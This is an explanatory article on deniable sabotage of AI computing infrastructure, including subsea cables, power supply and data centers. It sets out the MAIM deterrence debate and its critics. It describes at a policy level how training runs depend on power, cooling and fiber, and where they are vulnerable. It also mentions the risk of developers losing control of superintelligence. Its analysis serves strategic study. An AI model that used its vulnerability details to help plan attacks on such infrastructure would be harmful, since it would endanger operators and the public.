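# Ambiguous sabotage of AI computing: subsea cables, power supply and data centers

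## What AI computing depends on and what makes sabotage ambiguous

Ambiguous sabotage is deliberate damage that could pass for an accident, or whose sponsor can plausibly deny responsibility. In artificial intelligence, the targets are the data centers that hold AI chips, the power stations and grids that supply them, and the fiber-optic cables, on land and under the sea, that link data centers to one another and to their users. Sabotage of this infrastructure can be ambiguous because storms, worn equipment and careless ship crews also damage it.

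The subject entered debates about AI policy with *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They argued that no great power would let a rival gain overwhelming superiority in AI, and that states would disable threatening projects to prevent this. They named the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Whether such a standoff could hold depends partly on strategy and partly on practical matters, such as where the chips are and what they need to run.

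### A training run

Training is the weeks or months of computation that produce an AI model. Inference is running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. Both use compute, or processing capacity, which comes mostly from specialized chips.

A language model learns patterns from text through a vast number of small calculations. Ostrovsky (2026) puts a recent training run for one of the most advanced models at about 10^26 calculations in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. If every person on Earth did one calculation a second, they would take about 400 million years to finish. Companies finish in months by dividing the work among hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip most used for AI.

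Dividing the work makes the chips depend on each other. Each GPU processes a slice of the training data and passes its results to all the others, and then they all update the model at the same time. Mark Russinovich, a senior Azure engineer, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that if any part of this exchange is slow, the rest of the GPUs sit idle until it finishes. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a very large hypothetical run would update the model about every five seconds, or about 1.8 million times over 100 days. A group of chips networked this tightly is called a cluster, and it functions as one machine during a training run. Engineers save copies of the model during the run, called checkpoints, so a stoppage loses only the work done since the last copy.

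Builders pack the chips close together because shorter links allow faster exchanges. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall. Its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes, while a rack in an ordinary data center draws around 10 kilowatts. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove all the heat from Nvidia's rack, so it needs liquid cooling. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes how coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and transfers its heat to a water circuit, and how large chillers outside the building release the heat to the air. A cluster therefore needs continuous cooling as well as continuous power.

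The amount of water a data center draws from the local supply depends on its design. Larger facilities can draw up to five million gallons a day, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). Microsoft's newer site in Atlanta recirculates its coolant in a closed loop, and the company says the first fill takes about as much water as 20 homes use in a year.

Data centers get electricity from the public grid, on-site generators, or both. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was to start on its own natural gas plant and connect to the grid as it grew. Backup generators, typically diesel, cover short interruptions. The mix is shifting quickly. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), a January survey of announced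 projects, found that the largest proposals were multi-gigawatt campuses whose developers intend to build and operate their own off-grid supply. Not all of these campuses will be built. Such a campus would keep running through a regional blackout, but it would depend on its own plant and fuel.

The last dependency is fiber. A training run on one campus makes little use of the outside network while it computes, but a run spread over several campuses depends on the long-distance cables between them. Microsoft has begun to spread runs this way, linking its Atlanta site, which opened in October 2025, to one in Wisconsin over dedicated fiber that is part of a 120,000-mile network. The company says it built the sites so far apart because it could no longer get enough land and power in one place.

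Such links run over land and will probably stay there for some time. In Epoch AI's hypothetical run, neighboring sites would need a connection of six petabits per second in each direction. MAREA, a transatlantic cable, has a capacity of 200 terabits per second, about a thirtieth of that. This comparison is unfavorable to subsea cables, since the hypothetical run is a hundred times larger than the biggest of 2025. Methods that synchronize less often would also need less capacity. With the usual method, though, frontier training runs do not pass through subsea cables, so a break in one would not stop a run.

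### A user's request

A user's request follows a different route. Suppose someone in Tokyo sends a question to a model running in Texas. The request travels through the local network in Japan, through a cable under the Pacific and then over land to the data center. Chips there that hold a copy of the model compute an answer, which returns the same way.

By Epoch AI's figures, a signal in fiber travels roughly 10,000 kilometers in about 50 milliseconds, while a model writing 100 words a second takes ten seconds, about 200 times as long, to write a 1,000-word reply. For most purposes, a company can therefore serve a distant country from wherever it finds cheap power. As a result, many users depend on subsea cables without knowing it, though a user in Dallas may not need one at all. Those who do depend on cables need a working route with enough capacity, but not necessarily the shortest one,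 since few people would notice the delay from a detour of several thousand kilometers.

Each request also needs chips, cooling and power only for the seconds it takes to answer. If a site goes down, another site with a copy of the same model can take over, provided it has spare chips and the operator has arranged the switch. Neither condition is guaranteed. The American Security Project reports that demand for AI compute exceeds supply, and Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) found that operators have had few real chances to practice switching between sites.

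A training run needs all the infrastructure it depends on to work at the same time for weeks, but a pause does no immediate harm to anyone outside the company. Inference can move from one site to another, but customers notice within seconds when it stops. Many data centers do both kinds of work, so one incident can have both effects.

### Why the computing sits in so few places

Data centers of all kinds use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), but that demand is concentrated in a few regions. AI computing is even more concentrated, because chips that must exchange results every few seconds work best side by side, and a single campus needs only one set of permits and has fewer long network links that can fail. The need for power also narrows the choice of country. In late 2025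 Epoch AI expected American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average generating capacity in the United States, 2.5% in China and around 90% in Britain.

The largest AI data centers now draw as much power as cities. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates their IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling. In November 2026 the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, ranked first at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946 and Stargate Abilene at 824. San Diego, by comparison, draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI infers these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

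Ranking by computing capacity gives a different leader, because some chips do more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 as the world's largest by that measure and gives Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, 7% of its capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Chinese site at 170 megawatts, or 18% of Colossus 2's power, so Huawei's chips there evidently deliver about two fifths as much computing per megawatt. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei has more computing capacity than Horinger. In data from June, Epoch AI credited it with the equivalent of about 130,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip commonly used as a unit of comparison, against a projected 1.1 million for Colossus 2. That gap matters for any theory of mutual vulnerability. If each side could disable the other's biggest site, the United States would lose far more computing, though China might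 find its smaller loss harder to replace.

The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

Losing even a very large data center would leave most of the world's AI running. The 86 sites that Epoch AI tracked in September 2026 held an estimated 44% of global AI compute, an average of about half a percent each. But the owner of such a large site could lose much of its capacity to train its next model, and that may be the loss that matters most in a race between a few companies and two states.

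Nobody can keep these data centers secret either, because their chillers have to stand in the open air, where satellites photograph them. The images cannot show who is using the chips inside or for what.

### Two separate doubts

When a cable fails or a data center loses power, a government that suspects sabotage has to find out whether someone caused it deliberately and who was responsible, including both the people who did the damage and any state that ordered it. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the other. Four kinds of event show the range of cases.

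| Event | Was it deliberate? | Who was behind it? |
|---|---|---|
| A storm brings down a power line | No | Nobody |
| A militant group claims an arson attack on a power line | Yes | Apparently the group, though the claim could be false or a sponsor could stand behind it |
| A merchant ship drags its anchor across a subsea cable, and the crew calls it a mishap | Unclear | The ship is known, but any order from a state is not |
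| A national military strikes a data center and says so | Yes | The state |

The open strike lies at one end of both scales. Iran's drone attacks on three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Gulf in March 2026 are an example, since Iran went on to declare eighteen technology companies legitimate military targets, as the Modern War Institute at West Point recounts. The anchor case, familiar from recent investigations in the Baltic Sea, leaves both doubts open. If the crew acted on purpose, it is ambiguous sabotage in the fullest sense. The arson counts as ambiguous sabotage only if a hidden sponsor was using the group.

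The comparison includes accidents because on the first day they can look exactly like the anchor case. The table describes what investigators know, which changes over time. They may prove intent without ever finding a sponsor, or quickly trace a ship's owner but never learn what the captain intended.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critical study of the case for an AI race, lists covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and kinetic attacks (physical force such as missiles) as the means that proponents of MAIM have in mind. Only covert sabotage is designed to leave doubt, which helps the attacker by making retaliation harder to justify. The doubt also makes any message the attacker meant to send less clear.

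### Three views of what follows

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that vulnerability to sabotage can restrain an AI race, because a state has less reason to attempt a bid for dominance if it expects rivals to disable it. They add that the threat works even if nobody can attribute the sabotage, since the deterrent is the prospect of losing the project rather than fear of reprisal.

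Critics of MAIM expect exposure to make conflict more likely. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states cannot reliably tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford argues that AI sabotage lacks features that make nuclear deterrence stable, such as a clear red line.

Skeptics of both positions think the danger is overstated, because most cable breaks are accidents and networks route traffic around them. In their view, governments risk building strategy and regulation around a rare event whose effects are usually brief.

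Evidence can narrow the engineering part of this disagreement, which covers how often damage is deliberate, how long repairs take, and how much work a company can move to other sites in the meantime. The rest is about how governments behave under uncertainty, where there is less evidence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible regimes for controlling advanced AI, says that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default outcome and reports considerable uncertainty about how stable they would be. Their stability depends largely on whether a government that has lost a cluster and cannot identify a culprit slows its program, retaliates against the most likely suspect, or attributes the loss to bad luck and rebuilds.

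## The case that exposed computing restrains an AI race

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang opposed any such project in *Superintelligence Strategy*, mainly because they expected America's rivals to sabotage it.

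The argument has four steps. A large lead in AI would threaten the survival of the states left behind. The projects that could produce such a lead are big, easy to see, and easier to damage than to defend. Rivals will therefore interfere with those projects. A government that expects interference will not make an open bid for dominance.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the great powers are already in this standoff and should try to make it more stable. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that predicting such a standoff is different from recommending it.

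### What rivals fear

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The military danger lies in what it could invent, and they distinguish two degrees of advantage it could give a state. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still work as a deterrent. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralize those weapons too, perhaps by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by building a missile defense that stops any retaliation.

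Rivals also have to consider that the builder might lose control of the system, which would endanger every state, including the builder's allies. China therefore has reason to oppose an American superintelligence whether or not it expects the United States to control the system. Promises of peaceful use would do little to reassure rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances.

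The argument relies on what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, AI research and development that runs with no human researchers. The United States and China were probably only months apart in AI in 2025, which hardly looks like a threat to anyone's survival, but a lead of a few months at the start of a recursion could become decisive by the end. In a podcast interview, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Hendrycks gave the example of a company with about 200 researchers that might suddenly have 100,000 AI ones, each working at 100 times human speed. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals time to act.

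Scholars disagree about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts. But deterrence depends on what governments believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that security officials may worry more about a decisive advantage as AI improves, even if nobody knows whether one is possible. Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States develops superintelligence alone. His main doubt is whether the Chinese establishment will take such speculative scenarios seriously.

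### Why the projects are exposed

Satellites can see the large data centers, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that their size and heat make it hard to put them underground, out of reach of conventional weapons. Hendrycks said in the interview that people would also notice if several hundred leading researchers suddenly went missing. He and Khoja also argue that security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable state to steal their information, and that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best chips for months or years.

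According to this argument, a government could protect its whole project, but doing so would take so many years and so much effort that the project would lose ground to rivals. A government in a hurry would therefore have to leave its project exposed. Hendrycks makes the same point about secrecy in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), a commentary on the paper. Many researchers at American companies have family in rival countries, and many others would fail to get a security clearance, so a project secured against foreign states would lose much of its workforce.

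The strength of this premise depends on how companies build data centers and how well they guard their work, so it can change. Hendrycks and Khoja claim only that AI development is vulnerable now and that fixing this in the near term would be costly.

### Why rivals would interfere

*Superintelligence Strategy* offers two historical precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s considered crippling China's nuclear program. Neither attack took place. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a stronger example, American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, which went beyond discussion. But in all three cases the target did not yet have a usable nuclear arsenal, as the United States and China both do now.

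Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think a government might take that risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the rival would otherwise gain a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves rapidly.

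Interference could also begin well short of war. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, so a government could start without first deciding that superintelligence was near. Some interference is therefore much more plausible than a missile strike, though small disruptions might not stop a determined state.

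Hendrycks said in March 2025 that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think China saw matters this way yet. The idea has since entered public debate in the United States, including outside the AI field. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported that a former national security adviser had called for Washington to prepare drills in response to China's AI development. The strikes in the headline were on Chinese data centers. One former official's proposal is weak evidence of what a government would do.

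### Why a state would hold back

A government considering a bid for dominance would have to pay for the project, alarm its rivals and accept a high chance of losing the investment to sabotage. It could decide that the money was better spent elsewhere without being certain of sabotage. Hendrycks expects states to keep competing in areas such as robotics, chipmaking and drones, where a lead would be less threatening. Even a state that went ahead would have to divert resources from research to protection.

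Delaney reduces the argument to three claims and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones hold. He gives 70% to China fearing disempowerment, 60% to China taking action that delays American AI by at least six months, and 60% to the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. The product is about 25%. These are one researcher's judgments, and the steps affect each other, since China would be less willing to act if it expected Washington to escalate. Still, the calculation illustrates a difficulty for the theory, which can be unlikely to hold overall even if each step is more likely than not.

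### From spying to open attack

Strategists call a series of increasingly severe measures an escalation ladder. The ladder for AI starts with espionage, which a state uses to learn how far a rival has come. The next step is covert sabotage, meant to spoil or delay the rival's work without an open confrontation. Overt cyberattacks come after that, and physical attacks on data centers come last. Hendrycks called physical strikes "pretty needless" in the interview with Frazier and colleagues because he expected less hostile measures to be enough.

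Deniable acts are mainly a covert step between watching a project and openly attacking it. *Against racing to AGI*, which favors deterrence over racing, warns that if AI companies became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest only on the threat of missile attack. The paper considers that dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja also want sabotage to serve as a signal. A state would use increasingly severe interventions to show its discomfort, and could use early ones to warn a rival that it had crossed a line. This fits poorly with deniability, since an owner who blames a failed training run on a faulty part receives no warning. A state that wanted to delay a project and also send a message would have to pair the damage with some other signal, which would make its role easier to guess.

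### Measures to keep the standoff stable

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls MAIM a "potentially stable" regime that could require care to maintain. Among other measures, it proposes that states communicate their escalation ladders so that rivals know which activities would bring which response. Hendrycks and Khoja consider an intelligence recursion the clearest case for disruption. They do not think every threshold has to be exact, but their critics dispute this.

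The paper also recommends building data centers far from cities. Hendrycks compares this to "city avoidance" in nuclear strategy, the idea that superpowers should aim at each other's military bases instead of their populations. If a data center shares a power plant with a city, sabotaging its electricity supply would also cut off homes and put more pressure on the government to retaliate. Campuses with their own off-grid power would avoid this problem.

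Transparency would reduce the chance that a state sabotages a harmless project out of fear. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries accepted mutual inspection from the air. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* proposes inspections in which an AI system examines a developer's code and reports to rivals only whether it complies with agreed rules. States could use their ability to sabotage a project as leverage to demand such inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence would thus lead to agreements that states can verify and enforce.

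Hendrycks thinks protection against terrorists and disloyal insiders matters more than protection against superpowers, and the later essay with Khoja warns against hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. This is the most awkward recommendation, because companies would in effect leave some of their most valuable work exposed to foreign governments for the sake of stability. Delaney observes that someone who preferred an American race would instead want hardened data centers, training spread over many sites and a firm commitment to retaliate.

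### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear doctrine that MAIM is named after, relies on the threat that a state suffering a nuclear attack will devastate the attacker in return. This requires weapons that can survive a first strike and some knowledge of who launched it. Under MAIM, rivals act before the event they fear and succeed if the project fails, so Hendrycks and Khoja think it can work without attribution.

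Unlike a nuclear strike, which is a distinct event, an AI project becomes threatening gradually, so a rival that wants to act beforehand has to judge from incomplete intelligence when to intervene. MAIM could also require sabotage in peacetime, possibly many times, whereas nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody uses the weapons.

Unlike MAD, which depends on each side having nuclear forces that the other cannot destroy, MAIM depends on each side being able to destroy the other's AI projects. This is why its proponents worry about hardened data centers, which would otherwise seem purely defensive.

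One of Hendrycks's comparisons fits MAD better than MAIM. He points out that China does not take down the American power grid, partly because the United States would probably respond in kind. This is deterrence by fear of punishment, so it provides little evidence about whether states can deter a project by threatening to disable it first.

Proponents also expect less of MAIM than of MAD, which they credit with helping to prevent nuclear war for decades. They want MAIM to hold only "for some years," until states can move to a deterrence regime that they can better verify. Hendrycks leaves open the possibility that states might accept superintelligence much later, on multilateral terms with clear sharing of the benefits. In the meantime, MAIM would still need nuclear deterrence, since fear of nuclear war is a large part of what would stop a victim of sabotage from escalating.

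### Which premises physical evidence can test

Physical evidence, such as studies of cables and power stations, can help show whether AI projects are easier to damage than to defend, and therefore whether rivals could interfere effectively and whether a state would expect them to. It cannot establish how much governments will fear a rival's superintelligence.

The effect of sabotage depends largely on how long the damage lasts. If a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, an outage of a few days would hardly affect the outcome, but losing a data center that takes a year to replace might change it. Delaney's six-month threshold is a reasonable guide.

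The restraint also depends on whether a developer can move its work. If companies could train frontier models across many sites, rivals would have to disable several at once to stop a training run. Simultaneous failures would be hard to pass off as accidents, so a state might have to choose between attacking openly and doing nothing.

Damage to subsea cables would not stop a training run, but cable investigations can show how often the sponsor of a suspicious act stays hidden and whether the victim retaliates anyway. If governments regularly retaliated on suspicion alone, covert sabotage would offer much less protection against escalation than the ladder depends on.

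Strong evidence that data centers can withstand damage or recover from it quickly would considerably weaken the case for MAIM, since both the ladder's final threat and the advice on where to build assume that the buildings are vulnerable. The other weaknesses that Hendrycks and Khoja describe, in chip supply and information security, would remain.

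## The case that deniable sabotage makes conflict likelier

Competition over AI can cause a war that would not otherwise happen only if leaders become more willing to use force and deterrence fails. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American policy research organization, sets out these conditions in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Supporters of MAIM expect exposed data centers to make leaders less willing to use force and to strengthen deterrence. Critics expect the reverse, because a doctrine of sabotage gives governments more occasions to attack and makes some attacks seem low-risk. Four critiques appeared between March and August 2025, and Hendrycks and Khoja answered them all in September.

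### Little to lose by carrying on

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr wrote the earliest of the four, RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Mazarr later restated their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could also block the attack, so the threat of attack gives each state a reason to hurry.

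A rival that wants to delay one leading project does not have to destroy a whole industry, so the number of targets matters less than it seems. The RAND paper's argument about what a government stands to lose is harder to answer. A government loses its AI program whether it gives the program up for fear of sabotage or carries on and is sabotaged. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, it may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage.

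Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. Such a state might divert money to protection and avoid the methods its rivals had threatened to disrupt. If it ignored every warning, other governments would at least be sure of its intentions and could consider "sober next steps." Hendrycks and Khoja concede a good deal here, because they describe slowing a determined state, and the next steps would presumably include the open attacks the critics fear.

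However, a state loses somewhat less by halting an intelligence recursion than by suffering a missile strike, because it keeps its data centers and can use them for ordinary business. The loss from covert sabotage falls somewhere in between. If sabotage delays the victim by only a few weeks, the victim has little reason to give in, so the RAND objection is strongest against the mildest and most deniable acts.

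### Missed progress and imagined progress

In his AI Frontiers essay on observability, Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes a government could make. It could miss a real advance, such as a powerful new model architecture, and let a rival reach superintelligence unopposed. It could also see an advance that isn't there. In Arnold's example, American officials notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The officials order sabotage, and China retaliates.

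Arnold thinks both mistakes are likely because governments can most easily track chips and data centers, but better algorithms or more efficient use of data may matter as much to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025 when it released its R1 model, having used far less money and infrastructure than American developers. Closer spying would help, but it could also raise tensions, since an agent who can observe a rival's research can often steal it.

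Uncertainty could also start a cycle of escalation. A government that fears being attacked because a rival thinks it is close to superintelligence has a reason to attack first, and the rival can reason the same way. Strategists say a confrontation has crisis stability when neither side has such reasons to strike or escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but say this would be true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that MAIM would reduce the danger by adding inspections and talks about which activities are unacceptable. This answer is incomplete because preparing sabotage can make a government's mistakes more dangerous. In an ordinary arms race, a government that overestimates its rival may waste money on weapons, but one that has prepared sabotage and considers early use prudent may attack. MAIM therefore adds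 danger unless governments would have resorted to sabotage anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja believe they would, but this is a forecast. Inspections would also take time to negotiate, and governments would be most prone to error before inspections began.

More recent work by Rendall and colleagues supports Arnold's point that AI is hard to measure. They point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments looking at the same systems may therefore reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and each may expect to win a war.

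### Threats that a rival can deter

In their critique, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that a state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war, a practice known as salami slicing. They also doubt that a government would carry out its threats, since the target could threaten it in return. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

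Existing norms make the threat harder to believe. Most governments regard training an AI model as legitimate business and a missile attack on a data center as an outrage. Wildeford and Delaney say MAIM would work only if governments started treating very large training runs as acts of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the objection about norms by saying that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They respond to the one about red lines by saying that a vague threat can work. American generals have suggested that they would answer a destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive an attack would have to be to provoke that response.

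This is a good reply to the demand for exact red lines. In his later review, Delaney lists a similar counterpoint, that Russia limits its flights into NATO airspace although nobody has specified what would get an aircraft shot down. But the generals' threat deters sabotage of American infrastructure, which MAIM would require China to carry out. Wildeford and Delaney cite essentially the same threat as a reason for China to hold back. The generals' example therefore weakens their objection about red lines but strengthens the one about credibility.

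That objection applies mostly to open or very damaging attacks. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller says there must be some threshold below which a subtle, limited or ambiguous attack would carry little risk of a nuclear response. Nobody, including the government under attack, can be sure where that threshold lies. A state that wants to disrupt a rival but fears nuclear retaliation therefore has a strong incentive to use deniable methods, and it could misjudge how far it can safely go.

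### When delay is too small a threat

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, is part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series whose authors speak only for themselves. It lists seven conditions for deterrence. The first three concern the red line: a rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing it, the deterring state can monitor it, and both sides understand it. The deterring state must also have the ability and the will to act. Finally, the threatened loss must outweigh what the rival stands to gain, and the rival must respond to losses and gains.

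He argues that MAIM's treatment of monitoring is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. But without inspections, a state may not know whether its rival has crossed the line, so it cannot convincingly threaten to punish the rival for crossing it. It would have to threaten other targets, such as projects or property with no clear connection to dangerous AI, which looks more like blackmail.

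Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with what each state learns through its own intelligence services and develop into a system of inspections. This avoids the circularity if spies can learn enough at the start. They probably can while security at AI companies remains lax, but the argument weakens as that security improves.

Abecassis's other main objection is that sabotage would probably only delay a rival's AI development. MAIM is meant to deter by denial, which means persuading a rival that its attempt will fail, rather than by punishment, which means persuading it that even a successful attempt will leave it worse off. But developers monitor a model closely during training, so they could notice interference and go back to an earlier checkpoint. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have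 reached.

A delay of a few months is a small loss compared with the prospect of dominating the world. To make a large enough threat, a state might have to endanger things unrelated to AI, which would turn denial into punishment and make escalation more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, as they do to RAND, that MAIM can be worthwhile even if it does not stop a determined state. Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers, where other states could see a violation and have more time to prevent it. He accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

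Abecassis also reports what happened in tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments. The teams for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects slowed down but continued. He had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he calls this a limited sample, and players risk much less than governments do. The games complicate both sides' arguments, because covert sabotage in them neither ended the race nor always led to war.

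### A warning with no sender

Hendrycks and Khoja want sabotage to deter even when nobody can attribute it, and also to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. Anonymous sabotage cannot deliver that warning, though it might still deter.

If large AI projects kept failing for no clear reason, a government might stop paying for them, even without knowing who was responsible. But repeated unexplained failures also look like engineering trouble, and the usual remedies are spare parts, backups and a second site. A company might treat sabotage as another cost of running a large cluster and never consider giving up.

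Sabotage works as a warning only if the target knows who is responsible, because a warning carries the condition that the damage will stop if the target stops a particular activity. A government that does not know who damaged its data center cannot tell which activity caused offense, with whom to negotiate, or whether giving way would help. The problem is worse when there are several suspects. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since Russia has little chance of competing. If the United States slowed its program to satisfy China and Russian sabotage continued, Washington might well conclude that China had broken its word.

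Deterrence also requires the threatened government to believe that its rivals will act, and perfectly hidden sabotage cannot create this belief. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in a blog post, *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, that every major power would have to be confident that some rival takes superintelligence seriously, that this rival will try to stop it, and that the attempt will either succeed or lead to total war. He compares this to nuclear proliferation, where states such as North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop them. He says a central danger is a real threat that nobody believes. *Against racing to AGI* similarly concludes that the main parties must already believe in MAIM before it can work.

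Deniability also makes the saboteur harder to deter. In a chapter of Kreps et al., Mueller notes that threats of retaliation have little effect on a state that expects its attack to stay secret. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the AI race either, because it might gladly exchange some of its own AI capacity for damage to the leader's. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen. However, an attack small enough to conceal may achieve too little to be worth attempting.

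Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that an earlier cyberattack had compromised it, and so overestimate its strength. Conversely, officials who expect a rival to communicate through sabotage may mistake an accident for a message. A power failure at a large American data center during a dispute over Taiwan could look like the start of an escalation, and officials who expected worse to follow would be under pressure to respond before they knew the cause.

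A misunderstanding would not necessarily lead straight to war. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that states do not start wars by accident, and he expects great-power war to remain the easiest kind of conflict to deter because the damage it would do is so obvious. He worries more about limited acts, which look less damaging and safer but can grow into something larger. The critics' case is therefore best read as a prediction of more frequent sabotage and more dangerous crises, with a smaller and less certain increase in the chance of a major war.

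### Secrets that both governments know

*Secret Wars* (2018), by the political scientist Austin Carson, examines acts that are hidden from the public but known to their victim. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew combat missions against American aircraft. American leaders knew and kept quiet, because publicity could have created pressure to widen the war. Each government understood what the other was doing, and their silence helped keep the fighting limited.

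Sabotage of AI projects could work in a similar way. A state might let its rival's intelligence services recognize its work while publicly denying responsibility, or send a private message explaining what had provoked the sabotage. The rival could then back down without public humiliation. Similarly, Delaney says that a state would probably begin with small acts, which would leave time to negotiate before a war.

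But the Korean case was easier in several respects. An attack by fighter aircraft was clearly deliberate, whereas a power failure often has an innocent cause. The armed forces of two governments were in direct contact, while the typical American data center belongs to a private company that may have its own reasons to conceal or publicize an incident. The two powers were also using secrecy to contain a war already under way. Sabotage under MAIM would take place in peacetime on a rival's own territory, where silence might be harder to maintain.

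Covert acts can therefore send a message, but they cannot both make it clear and fully protect the state from reprisal. *Superintelligence Strategy* and its defenders rely on covert sabotage to do both.

### What China is likely to do

Most of this debate assumes that China would feel threatened enough to act. The debate's accounts of Chinese thinking come from Western analysts and give that assumption limited support. Mazarr says most reports agree that Chinese experts do not foresee a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. These experts view the competition as gradual and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear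 determined to race to build it.

Mueller raises the possibility that China will choose to be a "fast follower," letting American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then copying the results and trying to apply them better. Sabotage would then be counterproductive, since it would damage the research China hoped to exploit, and espionage would be far more useful.

If these accounts are right, China has made no bid for dominance that it could give up, and it currently has little reason to sabotage American projects. That could change quickly if its leaders came to believe the United States was about to gain a decisive lead. Mueller therefore advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI in front of an insecure rival. He doubts that Washington could follow this advice, because AI companies influence public expectations much more than it does and have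 a strong interest in exciting investors.
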